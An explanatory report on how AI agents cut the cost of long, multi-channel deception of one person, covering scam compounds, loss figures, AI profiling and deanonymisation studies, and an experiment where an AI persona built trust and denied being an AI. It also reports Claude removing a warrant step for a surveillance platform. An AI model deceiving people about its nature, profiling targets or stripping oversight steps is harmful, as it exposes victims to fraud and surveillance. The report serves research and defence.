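# Agentic AI and the falling cost of sustained, multi-channel deception of one person

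## How long deceptions of one person worked before AI agents

A deception campaign against one person is a planned effort to mislead that person over many contacts, usually for money but sometimes for information, control or revenge. A campaign may run for weeks or months, and it often uses several channels, such as a dating app, then a private messaging service, then perhaps a website that looks like a stockbroker's. Fraudsters, stalkers, abusive partners and intelligence services all run such campaigns. In this report, the operator is whoever runs the campaign, the target is the person being deceived, and a persona is the invented or stolen identity that the operator presents.

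A mass phisher, by contrast, writes one message, such as a fake parcel notice, sends it to a million addresses and waits for a few recipients to type in a password. Each additional email costs almost nothing, so the phisher can accept a tiny success rate and doesn't need to know anything about the recipients. In a sustained campaign against one person, the operator has to reply to what the target writes, remember details such as her sister's name and change course if she grows suspicious. Until recently, a person had to do all of this, and each additional target added a good deal of work.

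Software can now do part of this work. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. An AI agent is a language model with a goal, a set of tools and a memory, which takes many steps without a person prompting each one. The tools connect the model to other programs so that it can search the web, send an email or post a message. The memory is mostly stored records. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so the software around it saves earlier exchanges, or summaries of them, and supplies the useful ones when the model next writes.

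Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine the model's output) and run the model on their own machines. The developer of a hosted model can close a fraudster's account, but someone running a downloaded copy doesn't need an account.

People carried out long deceptions well before AI agents existed. Understanding how they did it makes it easier to see what agents might change.

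### Contact, trust-building, extraction

The best-documented campaigns are romance-baiting scams, in which the operator builds affection or friendship with the target before steering them into a fraudulent investment or payment. Many people call this pig butchering, a name that some researchers avoid because it dehumanises the victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides the scam into hook (contact), line (trust-building) and sinker (extraction).

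Jean Booth went through all three. Juliet Linderman of the Associated Press reported her story in July 2026, and Fortune ran it as *'I want to cry, I want to vomit'* (2026). In January 2025 Booth was 43 and newly divorced after a 24-year relationship. She had just moved from Nevada to Maryland for a government job, then lost it when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. A man on the dating site Match wrote to her, "Good morning, beautiful." He called himself Daniel Rodriguez Fanelli, or Donnie, and said he was a military paratrooper. He was a little younger than she was, and in his photographs he looked handsome but not intimidating. She figured she had time and nothing to lose.

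To Booth, this contact stage looked like one man noticing one woman, but operators tend to run it much more like phishing. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed sent openers in bulk, including "wrong number" texts and messages from dating profiles, then sounded out whoever replied. One Malaysian survivor described having to collect facts in the first few conversations, including the person's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue. Workers moved promising targets to an encrypted messaging app, supposedly for privacy. This also hid the conversation from the dating site's fraud checks and began to isolate the target from other people.

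Building trust takes the longest. Over weeks or months, the operator becomes part of the target's daily life by sending frequent personal messages, echoing the target's interests and values, and sharing details of an invented past. Booth's relationship with Donnie lasted 237 days and ran to 10,449 messages, about 44 a day. The two never met or spoke on the phone. Everyone in her life warned her, and on some level she knew that Donnie did not exist.

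Donnie got money from Booth by claiming to be in emergencies. In August 2025 he was due at an airport, and Booth had driven to meet him. Hours after he was due, he sent a WhatsApp message saying that he couldn't get a plane ticket, was stuck and in danger, and needed money again. She sat in a car park in suburban Virginia and cried, knowing that she would send it. She lost $90,000 in total.

The organised syndicates of Southeast Asia tend to end the deception differently. They bring up money slowly, as advice from a partner who is supposedly good at investing, and then lead the target to a trading platform that they control. The first deposits appear to grow, and often the target can withdraw some of the gains, which is persuasive evidence that the platform is real. The operators then press for larger sums. When the target tries to take everything out, they invent a fee, a frozen account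 or a system error and demand more money to resolve it. They continue until the target has nothing left or gives up.

AARP, the American membership organisation for older people, published a victim's own account of being deceived by a persona called Daisy. One of the writer's daughters asked how anybody could know that Daisy was real, and hoped there was no trading involved; a friend's father had lost everything in an internet romance and killed himself. The writer went ahead with $20,000 anyway, and told a financial adviser of twenty years that the money was for a new car. By this stage the victim was helping the operator, because the lie kept the one professional who was well placed to object from knowing what the money was for.

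### The scam compound as an organisation

Much of this work happens in scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, run scams in shifts. Most of what outsiders know about these compounds comes from people who got out. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, and their study describes who does what in unusual detail.

The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts in the field, and accepted only people who were physically safe and steady enough to talk. Of the 145, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 held higher positions or supporting roles, such as team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also spoke to five victims from a Chinese peer-support group. For safety, they made no recordings and took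 notes during and just after each conversation. Two researchers then separately sorted the same subset of interviews into themes. Their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and where 1 is perfect. They kept revising the themes until further interviews yielded nothing substantially new.

A kappa of 0.82 means that two people read the same notes in much the same way. It doesn't measure whether the interviewees are typical, and people whom charities can reach may well differ from those still inside the forced-labour camps. However, drawing a random sample of people in the camps is probably not feasible.

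The team identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some are purpose-built complexes and others are converted casinos or apartment blocks. A compound's managers run it somewhat like a business park, supplying offices, dormitories and food, and arranging protection from the local authorities. Several "online investment companies" may operate on one site, each with divisions that specialise in particular scams. The companies have personnel departments and formal training. They also beat or threaten workers who miss their quotas, and keep them in debt through inflated charges for ordinary things, including, in one insider's case, breathing the seaside air.

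The researchers reconstructed the whole structure of one division in Myanmar, which had about 300 staff, from insider accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched, and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. They found that about 260 of the staff (87%) worked on contact and trust-building. The other 40 or so (13%) handled extraction, strategy, money laundering and the technical systems.

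In their abstract, Gressel and colleagues apply the 87% to scam labour in general, but the staffing of one division is too little evidence for that. The evidence for the split between junior and senior workers is stronger. In the interviews, low-level workers always did the first two stages, and insiders across the whole sample described a handover to senior specialists once the target trusted the persona. They said the reason was risk. Extraction is short, and the worker has to improvise and notice when the target has doubts. A clumsy message at that stage wastes weeks of work.

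The junior jobs, by contrast, are designed so that nearly anyone can do them. New arrivals get a playbook, scripts to copy and paste, and lessons in what one Malaysian survivor's trainers called "emotional value", along with a popular personality test. Another survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry. The role suited the scam because most men would not ask much about the industry, and she would look too rich to be after their money.

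Workers also drop a great many people. They look for money and for openness to manipulation, which they judge by signs such as loneliness, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. They drop anyone who has limited means, answers rarely, keeps voicing doubts or never warms to the persona, usually during contact or early in trust-building. Romance-baiting is therefore selective in a way that phishing is not. Because victims are the people whom operators chose to keep, studying them afterwards cannot show how the average person would respond to the same approach.

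### Why labour set the limit

Operators drop people because a scam worker's attention is limited. A worker typically handles dozens of conversations at once. If twenty targets each exchanged messages at the rate Booth did, and the worker wrote half of the messages, the worker would send about 440 a day, or one every hundred seconds through a twelve-hour shift, while pretending to be in love with each target. Few targets write as much as Booth, and scripts save time, but the workload still explains much about how compounds operate, including why workers copy and paste messages and quickly drop anyone unlikely to pay.

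Scammers could easily get software and equipment. A team leader told a trafficking victim in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, that a replica trading website that worked on laptop, tablet and phone cost a little over $200. It was harder to find people, who had to write convincingly in the target's language. To court widows in Portugal, for example, a company staffed by Chinese and Malaysian workers needed Portuguese speakers or translation good enough for flirting.

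Several operators can take turns building trust with a target, who expects the persona to remember on Thursday what was said on Monday. Each operator therefore has to write down which relatives the persona has mentioned, what the target fears and what the last promise was, and the next has to read these notes before replying. Mistakes are risky because the target often pays closer attention than the operator, who is handling dozens of such conversations while she has only one.

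Syndicates that coerced their workers also had to pay for guards, walls, dormitories and managers who spent their time on discipline, because the workers wanted to leave. Coercion also produced witnesses. The 115 low-level workers who talked to Gressel and colleagues could describe the quotas and draw the floor plans because the syndicates had needed them on site.

Police can also find a building full of people, but it is less clear how much this limited the business than it is for the other constraints. Gressel and colleagues call the compound model increasingly vulnerable to law enforcement, but they also cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators. If that estimate is roughly right, raids were an expected loss that seldom ended the business. The shortage of attentive, fluent, consistent writers seems to have limited it more.

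It is also the limit that language models affect most directly. From late 2024 on, the team asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. None described a scam that ran from start to finish without people, and several obstacles remained, including cost.

### What the official figures count

The most quoted figures come from two American agencies. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 23,159 complaints of confidence or romance fraud for 2025, with losses of $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, received reports from more than 49,000 people who had lost $1.3 billion to romance scams in the same year, according to data it shared with the AP. That is roughly $26,500 each, and an increase of at least 14% on 2024.

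One agency heard from more than twice as many people as the other for the same country, year and broad type of crime. The totals cannot be added, since a victim may well report to both.

Neither romance figure includes all the scams that end on a fake trading platform. A person who fell for Daisy and lost money in what looked like an investment could reasonably report it as either romance or investment fraud. The FBI recorded $8.65 billion in investment losses for 2025, its biggest category by far. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for $7.2 billion of the year's losses, according to FOX 29's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*. The published categories do not separate money taken by operators who spent months building a relationship from money lost to crude advertisements for fake coins. American losses to romance-baiting in the wide sense therefore exceed the romance totals,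 possibly by several billion dollars.

Age matters less than the stereotype of the lonely pensioner suggests. Across all internet crime, people aged 60 and over reported the largest losses to the FBI, $7.7 billion, about 60% more than the year before. But people in their thirties and forties, Booth's age group, reported $4.6 billion, according to AARP.

Outside the United States, a 2025 interview study by Cazanis and colleagues found that victims of various online scams had lost between 20 and one million Australian dollars, and most never got the money back. This range covers only the people interviewed and is not an estimate of Australia's losses. *Psychological and Financial Harms*, the Romance Scam Research Center's AI-assisted review of research on these frauds, includes the study. Gressel and colleagues cite tracing work that found more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passing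 through scam-linked accounts over four years.

All the complaint figures are too low, and nobody knows by how much. They include only people who realised they had been deceived, could bear to tell an official and thought it worth the trouble. Some victims do not report because they still hope the person will arrive. Booth half knew the truth for a long time while she went on paying. Under-reporting also makes trends unreliable, since a 14% rise in complaints might mean more fraud or more willingness to report it. The average loss per complaint could be too high or too low, depending on whether people who lost the most are more likely to come forward or more ashamed to.

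### Harm beyond the money

Victims rarely lose the money all at once. Lee and Boo (2025) analysed court judgments and found that more than 60% of the cases involved at least three transfers, according to a summary by the Romance Scam Research Center. In a study by Cazanis and colleagues, some romance-scam victims and relatives had sold major assets to cope with the financial consequences. Friends and family also described their own distress and costs, often while the victim was still talking to the scammer.

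Victims also lose the relationship, which was real to them. Ally Armeson, who runs FightCybercrime.org and has worked with 880 victims, told the AP that the person who gave them purpose "is a ghost they can't even mourn." Many of them have considered suicide, as Booth did that evening in the car park.

People who lose no money to a scam can still be harmed. Buchanan and Whitty (2013) found more distress among victims who had lost money, but substantial distress among some who had not. Cross and Lee (2022) studied fraud reports in which people feared for their own and their family's safety, and worried about what a stranger might still do with their identity and reputation. They chose reports that expressed intense fear, so their findings can't be used to estimate how common it is. Research on scams that aim at sexual access instead of money also describes sexual violence. There are no good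 estimates of how many victims suffer these harms.

Some of the people harmed never communicated with an operator. Frontline's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) describes Hunter, a man whose photographs scammers have used in hundreds of fake profiles for more than eight years. Some people who fell in love with the pictures went looking for him.

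## Choosing and profiling the target

Workers in the scam compounds mostly learned about people by talking to them. Researching each person beforehand would have wasted time, since most never answered the first message. An AI agent can do that research in minutes, so an operator can now choose someone and learn a good deal about her before writing to her.

### What goes into a profile

A profile is a file of facts that helps the operator decide whether to approach a target and what to say to her. It begins with her full name, employer, home town, photographs and usernames, because without these the other facts may belong to someone else. It lists her contacts, so that the operator can claim to know one of them and work out who is likely to warn her. Her routine shows when she is at work, travelling or alone in the evening. The profile also covers her finances, including her job, her house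 and any hint of savings or debts, and her worries, such as a divorce or a sick parent. Samples of her writing show how she and the people around her talk, which helps an operator who poses as a colleague.

Most people publish some of this themselves. A careers site lists employers and dates, holiday photographs show who was there, and an obituary may name a whole family. Strangers can often learn about a divorce, a move or a lost job like Jean Booth's from public posts and records. Data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal records, offer addresses, phone numbers and estimates of income. Customer records stolen in data breaches can add passwords and purchases. Stolen logins are worse because they let the operator read the target's private messages. An abusive partner may get the same access by hiding software, known as stalkerware, on the target's phone.

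A patient investigator could always assemble such a file, but an agent can now do it without one. It searches for a name or an email address, opens the results, keeps what seems to concern the right person, compares details across accounts and writes a summary. The operator can run it again a month later to check for changes such as a new job or a bereavement. Contact details are among the easier items to find. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents that collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%.

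### The click-rate experiments

Researchers have mostly tested automated profiles through spear phishing, which is phishing with a message tailored to one recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested an automated tool on 101 people. They recruited participants with flyers and emails around universities, offered them a $5 gift card, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched Google and read pages through a simple text browser until it had enough information, usually after two to five sources. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile, and the researchers counted who clicked the link in it.

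They divided the participants at random into four groups of about 25:

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control: ordinary spam, edited to get past filters | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| The AI tool alone | 54% |
| The AI tool, with a person correcting its work | 56% |

The tool found the right person and enough useful information in 88% of cases. In 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person. The researchers took about 23 minutes to compile a similar profile by hand.

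Heiding and colleagues concluded that the tool performed about as well as human experts. But the experts wrote one email for their whole group, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research, while the tool wrote a separate email for each person. The experts might have done better with individual emails too. Participants had also stated their university and field when they signed up, which made it much easier to find the right person. And with only 25 people in a group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates. Both models are now well out of date, so the experiment mainly shows what was already possible in 2024.

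A year later, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on at least one of the 268 emails sent. The study didn't test profiling, because the emails came from templates, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them cautious. One of those who clicked was an 85-year-old retired doctor who had recently come close to losing money in a real scam before the bank declined the transaction.

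*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) reports the largest test so far. The researchers emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Their software searched the web for each email address, read the first five results, wrote a profile, picked a plausible sender and composed a message. It used small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware. Of the 3,310 people sent a personalised email, 10.0% clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails.

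Among people about whom the search had found public information, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of perhaps one and a half to two. The almost threefold difference in the figures above overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to people about whom the search had found nothing. The researchers also sent generic emails to some 600 people who did have public information, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the email and on how much the search had found. The increase from personalisation is still a large gain for an attacker writing to thousands of people.

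### Linking an anonymous account to a name

People often write most openly under an invented username. They may use a forum account to describe debts or an affair they would never mention under their own names. An operator might try to identify the owner of such an account, or start with a named person and look for accounts she believes are separate. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested both approaches in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026).

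The first test used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Its recall, the share of people it identified correctly, was 67%, and its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%.

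For the second, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The software turned a summary of each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles had similar numbers. For each LinkedIn profile, it took the 100 closest accounts, had one model pick the most likely match and had a stronger model check the choice. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the matching accounts. An older statistical method, developed to identify people from their Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

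These users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they weren't trying hard to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall would probably be lower for people who are. Recall also depends on how much someone has written. They took Reddit users who discuss films and split each user's activity into two artificial accounts. With precision set at 90%, they could match 3.1% of the pairs that shared one film and 48.1% of those that shared ten or more.

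A recall of 67% therefore doesn't mean that any particular woman has a two-in-three chance of exposure. She may have posted almost nothing, or have no anonymous account at all. The second possibility also affects precision, as the researchers show with a formula:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people searched for who have an account to find. Of those people, the software matches a share T to the right account and a share M to a wrong one. F is the share of people without an account for whom it still offers a match. In an invented example, T is 50%, M is 2% and F is 5%. If everyone has an account (π = 100%), 96% of the matches are right, but if only one person in ten has one (π = 10%), about half are right.

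An operator can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated that, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, their software could identify about 9% of those who did, with 90% of the matches it returned being correct. This is useful to an operator who is searching thousands of accounts and will accept any target, but much less useful to one who wants a particular person, because the software will often return nothing. If it does return an account, he still has to decide whether the match is correct, though in a long campaign he may be able to check by talking to the target.

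People can also be identified from interviews. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with names removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, matched the projects that scientists described to published papers and identified 6 of 24. Lermen and colleagues named 11 of 33 and judged 9 of those identifications correct. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, describe an agent that works out a person's research niche from details of their methods, collects papers in that niche, and discards authors whose role or dates don't fit.

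Nobody has a list of the true names, so the researchers had to judge these matches themselves. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoided this problem by generating 822 artificial interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. It tested fifteen set-ups of recent models, and the best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. When six of the stronger set-ups labelled an answer as high-confidence, it was right 89% to 97% of the time. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

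Wen and Li also ran a smaller model over all 1,250 real interviews and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They may have missed some matches, but the difference from 48% suggests that people who have already talked about themselves in public are much easier to find.

### Criminals and security services

The best evidence of profiling outside of experiments comes from Anthropic, which looks for misuse of its Claude models. Anthropic can see what users ask Claude to do, but often not what happens to the people they profile.

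Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes someone on a Russian-language hacking forum who used Claude to analyse stealer logs, which are files that malicious software copies from an infected computer. They typically include saved passwords and records of the websites the owner visits. Criminals have long searched them for logins to use or sell. This person had Claude sort the websites into categories such as social media and games, count the visits, rank the owner's interests and write a profile of their behaviour. He was showing off the method to other forum members, and the report doesn't identify anyone who was harmed by it. Browsing records can expose interests and worries that a person has never posted anywhere.

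Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers several state-linked operations. The clearest comparison with earlier manual work comes from a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. According to Anthropic, the unit once had many teams of analysts and has shrunk to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Claude read sources in several languages and filled in templates on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and some private citizens. The files included birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts. The templates had a heading for "grab handles", a party term for leverage over a person. It is hard to see how one office could check many of the reports at that volume.

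A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and collects call records, texts and voice calls. An officer can enter a phone number and get a written dossier on its user. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the step that required a warrant. The consultant used Claude in place of a team of engineers, but other models, running on the service's own machines, write the dossiers. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the platform still works.

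The Iranian case involved two units with links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One, based in Qom, used Claude to build a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected users' identities from social networks. The other used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and identify 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Both units fed information into an existing case-management system, Arman, so Claude sped up surveillance that was already under way. Each person's file in Arman had a tab headed "action" and listed their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

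These services had sources that a scammer lacks, including phone networks and national registries. The scammer has to rely on information that is public, bought or stolen.

### Where profiles fall short

Some profiles describe the wrong person. Heiding and colleagues found this in 4% of cases, even though their participants had supplied their university and field. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right name appeared in the search results but the model settled on a different answer. In 81.6% of them, it named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview. A scammer who makes this kind of mistake usually wastes a message, but a security service may question or arrest the wrong person.

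Facts also go out of date. About one in ten of the emails that Czybik and colleagues sent never arrived, probably in part because some of the collected addresses were dead. A model's training data ends at a fixed date, so a profile that relies on it may mention a husband who has since left. Some people barely appear online. The same researchers found no public information linked to the email addresses of 48% of the university's staff, though those people could still appear in breached data or a data broker's files.

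Persuading someone also takes more than information about them. Czybik and colleagues had a senior researcher in the field write 100 of the emails by hand to compare with their software's. The researcher had the same amount of public information, with five minutes to read it and two minutes to write. The handwritten emails had a click rate of 24.2%, more than twice the software's. The software used small models, and the team got better profiles from ChatGPT in a brief trial, so the gap may well be narrower with current models.

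More information didn't always help the software. The people with the longest profiles clicked least, at about 6%, compared with 12% to 13% for everyone else who got a personalised email. Given more material, the models tended to paraphrase and move away from the concrete details that made a message feel personal. People with a large public presence may also be warier, but they clicked on generic emails only slightly less often than others, and that difference could be chance.

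*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examined which details help by asking 180 American workers to rate emails that GPT-4o had written using increasing amounts of information about their jobs. The participants knew that the emails were fake. When GPT-4o was given only their workplace, they said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses. This rose to 43.0% when it was also given their name, job title, duties, a colleague's name and a shared project. The steps in between made no clear difference. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) similarly found that people were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal.

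Wrong details had the opposite effect. One participant became suspicious of an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". That mistake may end an attempt that relies on a single phishing email, but an operator who plans to talk to the target for months can keep the first message vague and let the target fill in the details.

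## Keeping up a persona and building trust over weeks

A phishing email has to convince someone only once, but the persona in a long campaign has to stay convincing through hundreds or thousands of messages. The target may reread them and will notice contradictions, such as a brother who is later called a cousin. Scam workers use notes and scripts to keep the persona consistent. Researchers have recently built software that does this too, and one team has compared its software with people doing the same job.

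### What it takes to pass as one person

Some of the most useful evidence comes from software that poses as a scam victim. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system for studying scammers. It creates social media accounts for invented people, waits for scammers to write and replies using a language model. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scam accounts made contact and Chatterbox talked to 568 of them. Conversations that got past the first few exchanges lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days.

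A model has no access to the current date unless the surrounding software supplies it. In early trials, Chatterbox's personas wished people good morning in the evening, talked about weekend plans midweek and resumed conversations after several days without apologising for the gap. Scammers can easily catch such mistakes because they ask what someone is having for breakfast or whether she is still at work. The team had to give the model the persona's local time and ordinary hours for work and meals.

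The persona also needs a life story that doesn't change. A model will readily invent an answer about the persona's parents, and a week later it may invent a different one. Each of Chatterbox's 37 personas therefore had a fixed record of family, work, finances, appearance and tastes. The system in *Anansi* (2026), which engages job scammers in a similar way, keeps one such profile for a whole conversation, even when the scammer switches apps or hands over to a colleague. No profile can cover every question, so the software also has to save whatever the model invents.

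The software has more trouble retaining details as the months pass because it has to condense more and more of the conversation. A summary might record that the target is worried about her mother's operation but leave out the mother's name, and the persona then has to avoid the name or ask for it again.

Models also tend to write only when something prompts them, whereas a friend sends a photo of his lunch or asks how the interview went. Chatterbox did not try to solve this problem, for ethical reasons, so if a scammer stopped writing, the system did too. It did have to deal with suspicion, since most of the conversations included some test of whether the other person was real, and in a fifth of them the scammer asked for a selfie.

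People approved Chatterbox's first ten exchanges with each scammer and checked the conversation again after every ten further messages. Anansi's team also took over when a reply looked artificial. The scammers wanted the conversations to continue, and they probably paid less attention to mistakes than a real target would.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues replaced the operator with a model. Their agent's dialogue function wrote replies as a persona, who was a software engineer from Mumbai for women and a social media consultant from Delhi for men. A memory function summarised each day's conversation and supplied the summaries the next day with the latest messages. A timing function delayed replies and made them look like casual texting, because a model would otherwise answer at once in a tidy paragraph. It also kept the persona offline at night. After a long silence,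 a re-engagement function assessed whether the participant had said goodnight or might welcome a message, and sent one if the moment seemed right.

Daily agendas moved the conversation from food and hobbies towards more personal subjects. On the fourth day the persona claimed to be ill, which invited sympathy. On the fifth it mentioned helping a friend with an app, to prepare for a request on the seventh.

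The team recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten of the other 32 withdrew, which left 22 people from 12 countries, aged 18 to over 65. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each would text with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each.

One of the two partners was the agent, and the other was a person from the university who did this as part of their job after six hours of training in scammers' tactics. Both worked from similar personas and plans and kept the conversation platonic.

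At the end of the week, the participants rated each partner on a series of statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The agent scored higher on every scale:

| Scale | Example of what participants rated | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Being able to confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling less lonely after talking | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Expecting the partner to keep a promise | 0.076 |
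| Trust online | Being comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Average of the four | | 0.007 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if people really trusted both partners equally. By convention, researchers treat anything under 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

*AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), an article in WIRED, reports average ratings of 3.78 for the agent and 3.31 for the human. With only 22 people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8 of a point. Testing four scales also makes it more likely that at least one striking result is due to chance. After a standard correction for this, only the result for emotional trust remains statistically significant.

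Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, according to the paper, which also says that the agent received nearly twice as many messages as the human. These figures don't quite agree, since a 70% share would already be more than twice as many. The agent may have received more messages partly because it was always available. It answered within minutes and revived conversations that had lapsed, which few people could keep up for a week. The message count is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive each message was, although constant availability is one of the main advantages software offers an operator.

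On the seventh day, the agent and the human partner each asked participants to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) complied with the agent's request and four (18%) with the human's.

### How much the comparison can bear

The agent's persona asked the participant to try a productivity app that the persona had supposedly helped to improve, while the human partner suggested a puzzle game. Some participants who were willing to do a friend a favour may have declined the game because puzzles didn't interest them. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have aroused suspicion, which is reasonable, but they could have swapped the apps for half of the participants.

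The paper also calls the difference in installations significant without reporting a test. The same 22 people received both requests, so the p-value depends on how many installed both apps, which the paper doesn't report. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, the p-value would be about 0.03. With any less overlap, it would be between 0.07 and 0.18.

The human partners had six hours of training over two days, according to the paper, although Greenberg describes the human as an expert in romance scams. The researchers expect that real scammers would do better. Compound workers train for weeks and may practise for months, but many of them work long shifts under threat, in a language they barely know. The agent did better than briefly trained university staff, but the experiment doesn't show how it would compare with a skilled scammer or an exhausted one.

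The study's setting made it easier for both partners to gain trust. They introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had a university's assurance that they were acceptable people to talk to. Participants had also agreed to talk every day, whereas many real targets never answer a second message. The ten who withdrew cited a lack of time or interest. Many real targets also escape by losing interest, so the results from the 22 who stayed probably make both partners look too effective.

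Other limitations could mean that the study understates the risk. Most participants were graduates, and the researchers suggest that the group knew more about technology than typical targets do. The team ran the experiment in early 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Current models write better and handle much longer conversations, though their developers have also added safeguards against fraud.

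A week is short compared with the 237 days Jean Booth spent with Donnie. The agent had at most six earlier days to remember, yet it forgot one participant's name and introduced itself twice to another. A week-long experiment can't settle whether it would make many more such mistakes over eight months or whether a better memory would prevent most of them.

### Whether people notice

Only one of the 22 participants worked out unaided that a partner was an AI, according to Greenberg. Some others had doubts, usually because the partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked the persona whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the agent got names wrong, apologizing for being forgetful was enough to allay suspicion. The agent denied being an AI, as the researchers had told it to.

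At the end, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 answered correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which makes odd moments look like obvious clues. But the participants answered before they learned which partner was the AI, so they must have had real evidence but no earlier reason to weigh it. They also had a human to compare the agent with, which a real target may not have. Still, the result gives some hope that a specific warning could help someone who would never suspect an AI on their own.

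How well people detect AI when they know to look for it depends partly on the medium. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants trying to tell human online discussions from AI-written ones identified the human conversation 61% of the time. Longer conversations were not clearly easier to judge. AI is easier to detect in speech, at least for now. People who judged recorded dialogues in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were right 73% of the time, while the AI models tested as judges averaged 45%.

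Such tests leave out much of what makes texting look human. As *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) points out, they usually make the two sides take strict turns, whereas people send several messages in a row and interrupt themselves. A test with strict turns can't measure how a delay or an unprompted message can make a persona more believable or give it away.

### Closeness and attachment in larger studies

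Because the trust experiment was so small, it helps to compare it with larger ones. In most of those, participants were told they were talking to software. An exception is *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 492 students exchange written answers with a partner for about 15 minutes, on either small talk or more personal questions. The partner's answers had actually been written beforehand, some by real students and some by PaLM 2, a Google model in use in early 2024.

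When students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real students after personal questions, rating their closeness at 4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-step scale. After small talk, they felt closer to the humans, though that difference could be chance. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. All the answers were fixed, so no partner was responding to what participants said. A persona may therefore create closeness through what it confides, as well as through the attention that participants praised in the week-long study.

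Telling students that their partner was an AI lowered their average closeness score from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a person or an AI had written the answers. The students still felt some closeness, but the drop suggests that an operator gains something by hiding the use of AI.

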